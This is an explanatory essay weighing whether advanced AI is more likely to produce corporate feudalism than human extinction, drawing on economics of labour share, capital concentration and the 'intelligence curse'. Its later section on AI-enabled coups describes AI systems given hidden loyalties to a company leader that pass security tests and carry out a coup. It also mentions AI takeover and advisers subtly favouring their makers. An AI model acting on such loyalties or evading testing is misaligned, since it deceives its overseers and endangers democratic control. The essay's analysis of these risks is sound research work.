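# Is advanced AI more likely to lead to corporate feudalism than to human extinction?

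## What exactly is being compared?

Of the several ways advanced AI could end badly for humanity, public debate has focused mostly on human extinction and corporate feudalism. Human extinction means the death of every human being, so a disaster that leaves even a few survivors does not count. Corporate feudalism means a lasting order in which a few owners of essential technology, either firms or states allied with them, set the terms on which everyone else lives, and people cannot leave, vote the owners out or compete with them.

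People who fear extinction usually have superintelligence in mind, meaning AI that is better than the best humans at nearly all mental work. People who fear corporate feudalism don't need to assume AI that capable. Butterick argues in *Extinction-level capitalism* that AI working as intended could irreversibly turn a democracy into some other political order, without any malign actor, merely by amplifying the concentration of capital already under way.

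### The dispute since 2023

The argument took its present form in May 2023, when a group of AI technologists, including industry leaders, signed a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) replied the same month in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, published on the website of fast.ai, an AI research and teaching group. They argued that a "rogue human" with AI's help could do whatever a rogue AI might do, and much sooner. The history of technology suggested to them that the greatest danger comes from people who use a technology to gather wealth and power. They argued that the industry leaders who had signed were best placed to do that, and that the rules those leaders proposed would strengthen their position.

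Lazar and colleagues also argue that anyone who thinks existing systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone should shut down the data centres, while anyone who thinks the danger depends on some unpredictable scientific advance should deal first with the harms that have already begun. This was a fair challenge to the signatories in 2023, though it concerned urgency more than likelihood. The "rogue human" argument also partly supports both sides, since a person with AI's help might try to kill a great many people instead of ruling them.

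By the end of 2025, the critics were also arguing that talk of extinction itself helps concentrate power. O'Sullivan (2025) argued in *The Politics Of Superintelligence* that such talk presents the builders of AI as humanity's reluctant guardians, which helps justify huge investment, light regulation and leaving decisions to very few people.

Then, on 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Coxon had spent three years there and at its main rival, OpenAI, working on pretraining, the first stage in building a language model. In a resignation thread reported in Common Dreams' *Anthropic Researcher Quits, Citing Internal Fears That AI 'Could Kill Us All'*, Coxon wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that the people building AI sincerely believed it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment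 science (research on making AI systems reliably pursue what the people directing them intend), publicly agreed and personally estimated the chance at above 10% within ten years. Hubinger said that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence, but called the risk from present models low. Samuel Marks, a third Anthropic researcher, said that AI developers believe their technology could cause "human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)", according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026).

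Little of this was new. Fortune (2026) counted the episode as at least the fifth notable safety-motivated exit or mass statement from the leading laboratories since 2023. Two months earlier, more than 1,100 employees of such companies had asked the US government to support tools for pacing AI development. But the audience had changed. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) described an online panic as millions of people discovered that AI researchers routinely estimate the odds of human extinction.

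Critics also renewed their objections. In Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), Richard Seymour called the extinction warnings a bid for investment that distracts from damage AI is already doing. Ball complained in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI* that the industry had set the terms of the debate for years and that reporters had hardly asked where the claims came from. In *If You Think Your Product Could Wipe Out Humanity, It Shouldn’t Exist*, whose title repeats half of the 2023 dilemma, Current Affairs asked why private companies should hold such power over the human future, whether or not extinction follows.

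Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, replied that AI experts with no ties to the big companies are just as worried, and that the executives now giving these warnings gave the same ones before they had companies to promote. Those are good answers to the charge of bad faith, but they don't show which outcome is more likely, because people's motives for giving a warning don't determine whether it is correct.

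### What feudalism was

The word "feudalism" dates from after the Middle Ages. Italian jurists of the Renaissance coined "feudal" to describe a body of property law, and later writers applied it to whole societies. Montesquieu used it to describe a France in which private individuals held pieces of public authority and exploited their peasants, while Adam Smith used it to describe production governed by force instead of markets.

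Most English-speaking historians have used the word more narrowly, for the ties among the warrior nobility of western Europe between about 1000 and 1300. A lord gave a follower, the vassal, protection and an estate called a fief. The vassal owed loyalty and military service in return, by custom forty days of it in thirteenth-century France and England. Four features matter for the modern comparison:

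- **private jurisdiction:** nobles held courts and exercised powers of government as their own property;
- **personal dependence:** obligations ran to a particular lord, not to an impersonal state;
- **land held for service:** a vassal kept the estate by performing duties;
- **fused power:** the man who controlled the land on which people lived also judged and taxed them.

Even this is an ideal type. Elizabeth Brown, in a 1974 article, and Susan Reynolds, in a 1994 book, persuaded many medievalists that no single system of this kind ever existed, and some would now drop the word "feudalism" altogether. A claim that AI will "bring back" feudalism therefore compares a possible future with a simplified model of the past.

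The modern usage keeps only some of these features. In *Where is Digital Technology Taking Us?*, the economist Durand (2025) keeps relationships of dependence, the blurred line between economics and politics, and a logic of predation in which the powerful compete to extend what they control. Durand readily drops the rest. Feudal production was small and individual, whereas digital production ties the whole world together. Knights and fiefs have no obvious counterpart, and neither does the lord's duty to protect and maintain his men.

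The medieval comparison may understate how vulnerable people would be under corporate feudalism. Morozov's *Critique of Techno-Feudal Reason* describes medieval peasants as owning tools and livestock and using common land, so they could feed themselves. Their lord lived off the surplus, which gave him a strong reason to keep them working. People who depended on AI they did not own, and whose work the owners no longer wanted, would have neither protection.

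Morozov also distinguishes two meanings of "feudalism." Marxists use the word for an economic system, as opposed to capitalism. Most other historians use it for a political condition in which people are subjects of a private power that they had no part in creating and cannot appeal against, rather than citizens with rights. Corporate feudalism is feudalism in the political sense, while much of the debate over "technofeudalism" is about the economic sense.

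### Has rent displaced profit?

Yanis Varoufakis, the Greek economist who did most to popularise the term, holds that capitalism "has been replaced by something worse" (quoted in a review of Durand's book, *How Silicon Valley Unleashed Techno-feudalism*). His theory centres on what he calls cloud capital, roughly the servers, software and data through which platforms work. Lovink (2024), in a review of Varoufakis, discusses the theory alongside the work of the political theorist Jodi Dean, who argues that force and expropriation have grown so strong that nobody can still pretend the parties in the labour market are free and equal.

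The economic argument is that the largest firms resemble landlords more than industrialists if they now get most of their income from rent. Rent is income from controlling access to something others need, beyond what competition would allow. A manufacturer, by contrast, makes a profit by producing something and selling it in competition with rivals.

Morozov has argued since 2022 that the firms are ordinary capitalists. Spotify buys licences from music labels, turns them into a listening service and sells it. Google turns other people's web pages into a search service and sells the audience to advertisers. In 2020 Spotify lost $810 million while Google's parent company earned $41 billion. Morozov attributes the gap largely to the cost of materials, because Google pays publishers nothing for the pages it indexes. In a later article, which Durand summarises, Morozov added that four big technology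 companies, unlike lazy landlords, planned to spend $320 billion on AI infrastructure in 2025 and were fighting price wars with one another.

Durand replies that feudal lords also outspent each other, on castles and campaigns, and is more concerned with the effect on everyone else. Net private investment in the euro area, Britain and the United States collapsed after the financial crisis of 2008 and has not recovered, and productivity growth has fallen since the mid-1990s. Durand blames a "digital tribute" that drains profit from other industries. The evidence is thin for so large a claim. Durand concedes that inequality, finance and government policy also matter. The fall in productivity growth began before Google existed, and both data series stop in 2024, just before the spending that Morozov cites. *Same as It Ever Was*, published in New Left Review by one of the writers Morozov criticised,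 makes the milder claim that capitalism might be turning into something the word no longer fits.

The comparison with extinction depends little on who is right, because a firm could earn all its money through honest investment and still become able to dictate terms to governments, while a landlord can collect rent for decades without ruling anyone. Morozov accepts the term "re-feudalization" for the return of a particular feudal dynamic, and calls this a weaker claim with more analytical clarity. The dynamic that matters for this comparison is the loss of any way to escape a firm's power.

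### Inequality, monopoly and dictatorship

Power concentration is the gathering of economic, political or military power in a small group of people. It comes in degrees, most of which fall well short of corporate feudalism. Stead and Hobbs's *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* sets three conditions for the extreme case: AI enables one actor or a small group to acquire power, the holders use that power to severely disempower a majority of people, and the result becomes entrenched, so that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse it. The last condition is usually called lock-in.

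Inequality can be extreme without amounting to corporate feudalism. In spiked's *AI is ushering in a techno-feudal future* (2026), the urban theorist Joel Kotkin writes that Apple, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon are each worth more than Italy. The comparison is loose, since it appears to set a company's market value against a country's yearly output. Even if it holds, Italians can still elect a government that taxes Amazon, and they can shop elsewhere. A steep fall in the labour share, the part of national income that goes to workers rather than owners of capital, would not by itself take those options away. Corporate feudalism doesn't require poverty either. Butterick expects AI to raise living standards broadly in the near term while it corrodes democracy.

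Nvidia illustrates the difference between market dominance and corporate feudalism. According to Stead and Hobbs, its chips made up 83% of the AI chip market by value in the first quarter of 2026, so almost everyone who trains a large model depends on it. But Nvidia is subject to laws it does not write, and courts or legislatures can act against it. It also relies on TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer that makes about 90% of the world's most advanced semiconductors. Customers further down the chain keep some freedom too. For example, they can use open-weight models, whose learned parameters are released so that others can run the models on their own machines. Nvidia's position would become feudal in the relevant sense if governments had to accept its terms and no rival, court or electorate could change them.

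China helps show how corporate feudalism differs from state dictatorship. Its citizens cannot vote their rulers out, which meets part of the definition. But the Communist Party regulates the technology firms heavily and, on Durand's account, remains in control of them. Its power also depends on human officials, soldiers and police, who can refuse orders. Stead and Hobbs point out that heads of state have always needed a coalition of such people, any of whom might turn on them, and that loyal AI systems could make this coalition unnecessary. A dictatorship that ruled through AI it owned, and no longer needed its soldiers' consent, would count as corporate feudalism even if no private company had a share in it.

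### Extinction and the outcomes next to it

Extinction is more sharply defined than corporate feudalism, but people often use the word for other outcomes. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, October 2026) distinguishes three endpoints. Human extinction means that no living member of *Homo sapiens* remains, so a catastrophe that killed billions but left survivors would not qualify. Irreversible civilizational collapse means that people may survive but have permanently lost the ability to maintain or rebuild a viable civilization. Permanent disempowerment means that humanity survives, perhaps in comfort, but permanently loses any real influence over its future.

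The three endpoints can overlap, but none implies another. People live in scattered places, and some depend on modern infrastructure much less than others, so even if AI could wreck the world economy, anyone predicting extinction would still have to explain how the last survivors would die. An AI takeover, in which AI systems gain control of the world against human wishes, could lead to any of the three endpoints. Whether AI could then do without people depends partly on whether it is self-sufficient, meaning that it has enough robots, factories, mines and power plants to maintain and expand itself without human work.

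Corporate feudalism is closest to permanent disempowerment, but not quite the same, because the owners are human and still in control. Sienicki and Sienicki represent human agency as a single quantity between 0 and 1, and they acknowledge that this does not specify how influence is distributed among people. A world run by a thousand owners could score high if the number measures the agency of the species as a whole, but close to zero if it measures that of an ordinary person. Someone who says that humanity would "keep control" in such a world is referring to the species as a whole.

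The same paper gives a reason for keeping slow routes in the accounts. It splits the total probability of reaching any of the three endpoints into two parts:

*P*(endpoint) = *P*(catastrophe) × (1 − *Q*) + *P*(endpoint without catastrophe)

Here *Q* is the chance of avoiding all three endpoints once a civilization-scale catastrophe has happened. Extinction scenarios mostly concern the first term. A gradual loss of influence without any disaster falls under the second term. An estimate built only from disaster scenarios leaves it out.

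### What "more likely" leaves open

Marks's phrase "or similarly bad outcomes" shows the problem with thresholds. Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, asks what could possibly be *similarly* bad. The question also applies to surveys, such as one Alexander cites that asked AI researchers about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". A respondent who feared only extinction and one who feared only disempowerment could give the same number.

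Benthall adds that more mundane harms are far more likely than extinction. That is probably true, partly because a harm can be much less severe than extinction and still count. Kotkin writes that "the barons still rule", and if today's economy already counts as feudal, then feudalism is certain and there is nothing left to compare. A stricter definition makes it harder to show that feudalism is more likely than extinction. Butterick's point that the political danger needs no extra conditions is persuasive for a gradual weakening of democracy, but less so for an irreversible change, since irreversibility is itself an extra condition. Sienicki and Sienicki insist that permanence needs its own evidence. Decades without recovery would not prove that recovery was impossible.

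The time horizon matters as much. Coxon spoke of the end of this decade and Hubinger of the next ten years, while Butterick describes gradual corrosion and names no date. Over a short period, a sudden event can run its full course, but a slow one may only have begun. As the date considered moves later, the probability that extinction has occurred can only rise, because extinction is irreversible, while the probability that a feudal order is in place can fall, because the order may be overthrown or its subjects may die out.

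Corporate feudalism could come before extinction but not after it, so the comparison also depends on whether we count which comes first or how the future ends. In an invented example of 100 equally likely futures, feudalism takes hold in 40, and 25 of those later end in extinction. Another 10 go directly to extinction. Feudalism comes first in 40 futures and extinction in 10, so feudalism looks four times as likely. But 35 futures end in extinction, while feudalism survives in only 15.

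## How could ownership of AI make everyone else dependent?

The economic route to corporate feudalism begins with ordinary hiring decisions. A company that can rent an AI system for less than a salary has a reason to stop recruiting. Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, imagine a system that by 2030 does a junior employee's work faster and better for $10,000 a year, at least 80% less than the employee costs. They expect few companies to fire everyone at once. Most would stop hiring junior staff, let promotions and departures shrink the junior ranks, and use a recession or a bad quarter as an excuse for layoffs. As the systems improved, companies would do the same to each higher rank in turn. Those that refused to replace workers would lose business to competitors that did.

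The money that once paid the employee is split among customers, who get lower prices, the employer, who keeps some as profit, and whoever supplies the AI. The supplier's share depends on competition. If a dozen firms sell much the same system, none of them can charge much more than it costs to run. A supplier without rivals could raise its price from $10,000 to nearly $50,000 before the employer would be better off hiring a human again, and everything above a competitive price would be rent. Even that limit would weaken over time, because once companies have stopped training juniors, there may be no qualified people left to hire.

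Workers would lose bargaining power as well as pay. Drago and Laine point out that Silicon Valley firms served gourmet meals and did their programmers' laundry because the programmers could go elsewhere. Governments have a similar motive for building schools, since educated citizens pay more tax. People whose work nobody needs would have little to withhold if companies or governments refused to provide such things.

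### How far falling wages go

Suppose the richest 1% own 35% of all capital and earn 7% of all wages. With a labour share of 50%, they receive 7% of one half of national income and 35% of the other half:

0.50 × 7% + 0.50 × 35% = 21%

If AI then cuts the labour share to 10%, they receive:

0.10 × 7% + 0.90 × 35% = 32.2%

That is a large rise, but the other 99% still get about two thirds of all income. Even if wages disappeared, the top 1% would receive only 35%, their share of capital. To go higher, they would have to own more:

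| Labour share | Top 1% own 35% of capital | Top 1% own 54% | Top 1% own 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 21.0% | 30.5% | 48.5% |
| 10% | 32.2% | 49.3% | 81.7% |
| 0% | 35.0% | 54.0% | 90.0% |

The middle column is plausible. *Capital in the 22nd Century* (Trammell and Patel, 2025) reports that the richest 1% of Americans already owned 54% of the publicly traded stock held by households in 2023. Raising the top 1%'s share of capital from 35% to 54%, without changing wages, increases their income almost as much as cutting the labour share by four fifths.

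Wealth is unevenly spread within the 99%, and about a quarter of Americans have none or owe more than they own. In the example, a person who lived entirely on wages would lose four fifths of their share of national income, and the economy would have to grow fivefold to restore their pay. So a falling labour share can leave many people dependent on transfers long before a tiny group owns nearly everything. But those people could still vote to tax the owners. A feudal order would also require ownership to become more concentrated and the owners to be able to keep what they own.

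### Why ownership might concentrate

Trammell, an economist, and Patel, a podcaster, think full automation would concentrate ownership by default. They define full automation as a state in which machines are plentiful and can make everything people value, or a close substitute. People might still work, and even earn high wages, but production would not require them.

Trammell and Patel start from Thomas Piketty's argument in *Capital in the Twenty-First Century* (2013) that inequality tends to grow from one generation to the next, because the rich save more than the poor and earn higher returns. They think he was wrong about the past. A worker with two hands gains little from a third hammer, so as the rich accumulated capital, each extra unit earned less, while workers with better equipment earned more.

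Economists measure this effect with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which is the percentage by which firms change their ratio of machines to workers when the relative price of the two changes by 1%. In the standard model, the ratio of capital income to wage income is proportional to capital per worker raised to the power (σ − 1)/σ. If σ is 0.5, the exponent is −1, and doubling capital per worker halves the ratio. If σ is 2, the exponent is 0.5, and the same doubling raises the ratio by about 41%. Piketty's spiral can therefore occur only if σ is above 1. Trammell and Patel cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found strong evidence that σ has not been above 1 in the United States.

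Robots that could build and run other robots would change that. Returns on investment would no longer fall for lack of workers, and whoever saved most and invested best would keep pulling further ahead. Trammell and Patel measure this inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same and 1 when one person has everything. In the United States it is 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and probably well over 0.9 for publicly traded stock. They suggest that after full automation the figure for income might settle at around 0.95, even if everyone saved at the same rate and earned the same return. The highest figure recorded for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

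Returns are also unlikely to be equal. Many AI companies grow fastest while they are still private, when only founders, early employees and large investors can own them. Private firms' share of US corporate capital has risen from 8% in 2000 to 19%. Trammell and Patel conclude that without heavy redistribution, almost everything would eventually belong to the most patient heirs of whoever was richest when automation arrived.

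The economist Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, accepts that capital's share of income could rise substantially but doubts that it would approach 100%. For that to happen, capital would have to grow without limit, unless machines became perfect substitutes for people at every task. Investors would keep adding machines only if each new one earned enough to cover its loss of value and the return savers want. AI hardware might lose 30% of its value each year, mostly because better hardware replaces it. If savers want another 3%, every additional machine must return at least 33% a year, however many already exist. Returns would probably fall below that at some point, and capital's share might then settle at 60%, 70% or 80%.

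This is a good objection to the claim that a few heirs will inherit everything, but a weaker one to the claim that everyone else will become dependent. A labour share of 20% would still leave people who live on wages with far less of the economy than they have now.

Other critics doubted the scenario's assumptions. In *Dos Capital*, a survey of the replies, Zvi objects that Trammell and Patel assume, without saying so, that human property rights survive and that people stay in charge of machines that are better than them at everything. If either assumption fails, the owners are at risk too. The analyst Ben Thompson, whom Zvi quotes, found it more realistic that AI would escape human control than that AI this capable would still obey today's property law.

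### What the figures show so far

American workers' share of income is falling. Pay and benefits made up 49.6% of US gross domestic income in the third quarter of 2026, putting 2026 on track to be the only year since 1929 below half, according to Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026). In February, Fortune (2026) put the same measure at 51.4% for the third quarter of 2025 and 58% for 1980. On those figures, the share fell 6.6 percentage points in 45 years and then 1.8 points in one. Corporate profits meanwhile grew from 6% of income to nearly 12%. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026* reports a record low in a different official series.

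AI's contribution to this decline is much less clear. *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (EconoTimes, 2026) covers a speech in which the Federal Reserve official Barr said the decline began in 2001. GDN Online lists weaker unions and globalisation among the causes. Scheid (2026), writing for S&P Global, attributes the latest fall partly to AI adoption, but also notes that the official labour share has averaged 55.5% since the start of 2020, against 62.4% in the 1980s. Much of the drop therefore came before companies had any AI that could replace many workers. The past year's acceleration is the part AI might best explain, but one year is limited evidence.

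Not everything that workers lose goes to the owners of AI. Rental income in the national accounts includes the rent homeowners would receive if they let their homes, according to ITIF, a technology think tank. Between early 2015 and early 2026, rental income rose 92% while wages and salaries rose 68%, a difference ITIF blames on a shortage of new housing.

The evidence for concentration is stronger. Nvidia dominates AI chips and depends on TSMC to make them, so two companies control the hardware. Amazon, Microsoft and Google run most of the world's rented computing. *Artificial Power* (2025), by the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, lists six main model developers: Microsoft, Google, Meta, xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic. These six are not fully independent, since Microsoft backs OpenAI, and Amazon and Google both back Anthropic. The cost of entry has also risen sharply.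 In September, Fortune (2026) reported that US net imports of "large computers", the customs category for AI servers, had reached an annual rate of $450 billion, up from roughly $50 billion a year through 2023.

AI companies can't necessarily charge high rents just because there are few of them. When the AI Now Institute wrote, OpenAI had lost $5 billion and Anthropic had burned through $5.6 billion, so both were selling below cost. The institute expected cloud companies to gain more reliably, because they get paid for computing whichever model wins and keep the data centres if the boom ends. These firms are powerful but still subject to the courts, where, the institute noted, the US government had proved that Google held illegal monopolies in search and advertising.

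### The intelligence curse

Drago and Laine worry most about what governments and companies will do when their income no longer depends on people. They call this the "intelligence curse," after the resource curse, in which countries rich in oil or minerals tend to grow more slowly and leave more of their people poor than countries with varied economies. They argue that powerful institutions look after ordinary people because those people produce taxes and profits or can threaten the institutions' hold on power. A government that lives on oil revenue needs only enough workers and roads to get the oil to port, and better schools would not earn it more money.

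AI could have a stronger effect than oil. Oil runs out, so oil states have a reason to develop other industries, and even the richest of them need people to staff their ministries and armies. Advanced AI would keep improving and could do the work of those officials and soldiers too. The companies that made it would collect rent from every business that used it, and governments would depend on taxing those companies. Drago and Laine use the example of teachers to answer the objection that some jobs will always need a human. Parents may well still want human teachers, but the state would no longer have an economic reason to pay for schools.

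By their comparison, the curse is taking hold when a government starts to depend on AI companies for revenue the way Norway and Saudi Arabia depend on oil. Oil supplies about 30% of government revenue in Norway and 75% in Saudi Arabia, whereas corporate taxes supplied 11.5% in the average rich country in 2022. By that standard, the curse has hardly begun in the United States, where, as Butterick notes, income and payroll taxes brought in 84% of federal revenue in 2023.

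Oil wealth has not been a curse for every country. Drago and Laine quote the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who compared Oman and Equatorial Guinea. The two countries had similar resource income, slightly above $8,000 per person, and each had kept the same autocrat since the 1970s. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, while in Equatorial Guinea infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109. Eibl and Hertog explain the difference by arguing that rulers spend on welfare when they fear revolt. Norway, by contrast, did well because it had built a stable democracy and a competent civil service before it found oil. A 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but that those with fairly strong democracies did not.

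Drago and Laine doubt that a state's fear of revolt would protect anyone for long once it had AI surveillance and cheap armed drones. They put more hope in democracy.

The analogy with oil states is weakest when it comes to customers. Oil states sell to foreigners who earn their money elsewhere, but if most people everywhere lost their wages to AI, it is not clear who would buy what AI produced. Drago and Laine reply that owners could trade land, energy, computing and robots among themselves, and pursue projects such as settling Mars. That is possible in a fully automated economy, but until then most companies would still need ordinary people with money to spend.

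### No malfunction and no villain

Butterick argues that AI could undo democracy while working as intended, starting from the premise that its makers are selling a replacement for labour. The essay borrows an example from the political theorist Langdon Winner, in which a machine that worked extremely well hurt small farmers without anyone having to plot against them. In the 1950s the University of California at Davis developed a mechanical tomato harvester that only the larger growers could afford. The number of tomato growers in California fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973, and some 32,000 jobs disappeared.

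The surviving tomato growers did not gain control of California's government, so Butterick needs a further step to get from concentration to political dependence. He predicts that AI companies will resist high taxes and instead provide benefits themselves, perhaps including food and health care, like nineteenth-century company towns. Public benefits come with legal rights, so an American can insult the government and still collect unemployment pay. A private company could make good behaviour a condition of the contract, and people who relied on it for basic needs might side with it against a government that tried to regulate it.

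This is the part of Butterick's argument that most resembles feudalism, and also the most speculative. Butterick gives credit reports and employers' health insurance as examples of private systems that already hold such power. Both can make people's lives miserable, but legislatures regulate them.

Butterick's scenario needs no villain, but it does need several assumptions. For his trends to end in a lasting feudal order, AI must replace most labour, its owners must keep their market power, redistribution must fail, and voters must be unable to reverse the result. If each of these had a 70% chance of being true, given that the ones before it were, the chance of all four would be about 24%. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how an outcome can be unlikely even when each step towards it is likely. The conditions do reinforce one another, since people who have lost their economic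 value will find it harder to win redistribution or other concessions.

### Could people still escape?

Replacing most labour may prove harder than replacing most tasks. Trammell and Patel accept that if production still needed people for even a few important things, demand for those people could rise sharply and labour's share of income might increase. But this would give power only to those who could do that work, so a small group of indispensable specialists could earn a fortune while everyone else had no leverage.

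Market power has more obvious weaknesses. *AI Risk and the Resource Curse*, a letter on the website of the education company DeepLearning.AI, starts from the same oil analogy and concludes that the remedy is to make AI available to everyone. Open weights do part of that, because a company that can run a free model has no reason to pay a high price for a similar one. Albrecht's point about obsolescence also applies, since a firm whose best product is out of date in a year has to keep improving it to stay ahead. The builders of a new technology have also often captured little of its value. Trammell and Patel give the example of railways, which mostly benefited people who bought and sold goods rather than the railways' owners.

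Free weights still have to run on somebody's computers. If the few companies that own enough computers set the terms, they can collect rent on data centres instead of on models. Butterick also expects AI suppliers to watch which of their customers' products succeed and then sell the same thing themselves. Competition would protect people much better from feudal control by a few owners than from poverty. Even perfect competition would not bring wages back, because it would make AI cheaper and so make it harder for a person to charge more than the AI costs. The investor Garry Tan had argued that open markets work better than redistribution, and Zvi replied that low prices don't help someone with no income.

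Taxation could deal with the poverty. Trammell and Patel think full automation would make redistribution easier in one respect, because governments would no longer need to let people keep high earnings as a reward for hard work. Zvi adds that a very small tax could keep everyone comfortable in a world that rich.

Capital is hard to tax because it can move. Trammell and Patel imagine an investor with equal amounts in two countries, one of which raises its tax, so that all new investment goes to the other. The low-tax country would then have twice as much capital as the high-tax one after about a decade if the return is 5% a year, or within a year if it is 100%. Drago and Laine also fear that any state that taxed AI to pay its citizens an income would fall behind its rivals.

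Trammell and Patel therefore want a worldwide progressive tax on capital. Albrecht replies that a worldwide tax would stop capital moving abroad but would not make anyone save. Investors who insisted on the same return after tax would build fewer machines, so workers would earn less. This matters most while wages are still a substantial share of income, because once they had almost vanished, the tax could not reduce them much further.

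According to Zvi, the economist Tom Holden would tax consumption instead, which discourages investment less. In a later addition to their essay, Trammell and Patel agree that a flat consumption tax, paid out equally to everyone, could be efficient. But they think that if large investors still earned higher returns, very few people would eventually own all capital. Everyone else might then live well on the owners' taxes, while the owners kept control of the capital. Whether that counted as feudalism would depend on whether the public could still enforce the tax.

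Public ownership goes further, since it gives citizens the capital as well as the income. Norway's oil fund, for example, holds more than $2 trillion. Trammell and Patel note that a state could own all the capital in an automated economy without planning production centrally, because AI entrepreneurs could compete on its behalf. Butterick is wary even of a reported 2026 proposal for the US government to buy a stake in an AI company, because the government would then profit from a firm it was supposed to regulate. Public ownership also protects people only as long as they control the state. Butterick points to Venezuela, which was a stable democracy for decades until Hugo Chávez put loyalists in charge of the national oil company, spent its revenue on popular programmes and used the resulting popularity to end term limits.

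Trammell and Patel think democracy could survive even if labour lost its economic value, because people can have power through what they can destroy as well as what they produce. Their example is something like the threat of an engineered virus, too weak to bring the world down but strong enough to win ordinary people a say. But they may not have this power, since whoever owns the best AI would probably also have the best defences. The AI researcher Jan Kulveit, whom Zvi cites, expects people's share of the capacity for violence to fall to zero along with their share of capital.

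A better hope is that people act before they lose their leverage. Butterick concedes that the AI companies still "need us more than we need them", and the American tax figures support this. Laws and institutions that voters set up now could survive after the voters' work loses its value, much as Norway's democracy survived the arrival of oil money. But Norway's government still needed Norwegians to run its offices and serve in its army.

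## Would firms rule, or would states?

The need for soldiers and officials who will carry out orders has limited every ruler so far. It also weakens dictatorships, as the political scientist Gunitsky points out in *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!* (2026). The most capable subordinates are the most dangerous, since a general who can win wars is also well placed to lead a coup. Dictators have therefore tended to promote people who are loyal but mediocre, which makes their states govern badly.

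Wealth has the same limit. A billionaire can pay guards, lobbyists and perhaps a private army, but those people can take the money and change sides. An owner of AI could use wealth to rule if the AI replaced these people, or if state officials came to depend on the AI.

Gunitsky and the security expert Bruce Schneier see two ways that AI could help an autocrat. It could monitor subordinates, for instance by flagging a change in a local official's spending or meeting schedule, so the autocrat wouldn't have to rely on informants, who have interests of their own. It could also replace subordinates. Monitoring makes disobedience riskier, but closely watched soldiers can still refuse to shoot. Replacing them with machines might remove that possibility.

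### AI-enabled coups

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), a report for the research group Forethought, examines how a small group, or even one person, could use AI to seize power in an established democracy. It considers AI that surpasses top human experts in fields such as weapons development, strategic planning and cyber offence. It identifies three risk factors: AI loyal to one leader, AI with hidden loyalties, and exclusive access to the most powerful systems.

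Loyalty to one leader is the simplest of these. A head of state could press for military AI that puts their commands first, even when they broke the law. Armed forces would probably be cautious about deploying weapons that need no soldiers, but competition with other countries could make them hurry. After a coup, strikes and civil disobedience might achieve nothing, because AI could do the strikers' jobs. The new ruler could even replace the people who had supported the coup.

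A coup would not require a fully automated army. Hadshar (2025), in *Extreme power concentration*, a profile for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, notes that a few battalions have sometimes taken power by persuading other forces not to intervene. She also acknowledges that coups almost never happen in mature democracies. That record is reassuring about the present, but it comes entirely from a time when a coup needed many human supporters.

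Hidden loyalties would give the leaders of AI companies an opportunity to seize power that most politicians lack. A chief executive who had already replaced much of the staff with obedient AI could tell it to make the next generation of models secretly loyal. That generation would help design later ones, and no other human would need to know. Military robots with hidden loyalties might pass every security test and then carry out a coup once the armed forces had deployed them. Davidson and colleagues think company leaders pose the greatest risk, though government officials or foreign adversaries could also plant such loyalties. The plan would fail if testers found the loyalty in any generation, so it would work best for a company whose models are much more sophisticated than the testers' own.

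Exclusive access could produce that kind of advantage. Cotra (2026), in *Could a company overpower nations?*, observes that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have been within a few months of each other for the last couple of years. If AI greatly accelerated AI research, the same few months would mean a much larger gap in ability. If research ran 20 times faster, hypothetically, a three-month lead would equal five years of progress at today's pace.

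Cotra compares defence against AI to police work, in which police need cars to catch criminals in cars. If one company's AI were far better than every other system, the army and the police might have to rely on that company for protection, even against the company itself. The company could sell them AI that was loyal to its chief executive. It could also keep its best AI to itself and use it to develop weapons that threatened the US military. These scenarios depend on AI progress being fast enough for the leading company to pull far ahead of its competitors.

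A group that seized one government would not control most of the world. According to 80,000 Hours, no country accounts for more than a quarter of world output, and no company accounts for as much as 1%. It describes a coup as one step towards control of humanity's future, or perhaps the final step if power were already very concentrated.

The plotter also takes a risk, because a ruler who replaced every official with AI would have to trust the AI completely. Gunitsky opens with a fable by Stanisław Lem in which a robot king kills his ministers and family, then merges with his capital so that nobody is left to betray him, but his own dreams start to plot against him. People who doubted that the AI was aligned might hesitate to use it for a coup, and 80,000 Hours lists this among the reasons power may stay distributed. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (Anastasopoulos and Lian, 2026) also argues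 that AI has inherent weaknesses as a tool of repression.

### Elections that matter less

Power could also concentrate without a coup. In Hadshar's account, elections continue, but governments have less reason to serve voters because of something like the intelligence curse. Change happens too fast for a vote every few years to have much influence on it. Lobbying and misinformation also distort the vote, and people increasingly rely on AI advisers that may subtly favour the companies that built them.

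In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Hadshar describes a scenario in which voters choose whichever candidate offers the best material benefits, while a small group of oligarchs decides foreign policy and investment. The voters accept this because they are getting richer. The interviewer, Qureshi, quotes Hadshar's doubt that checks and balances, which developed over centuries for people working at human speed, will keep working when AI acts much faster.

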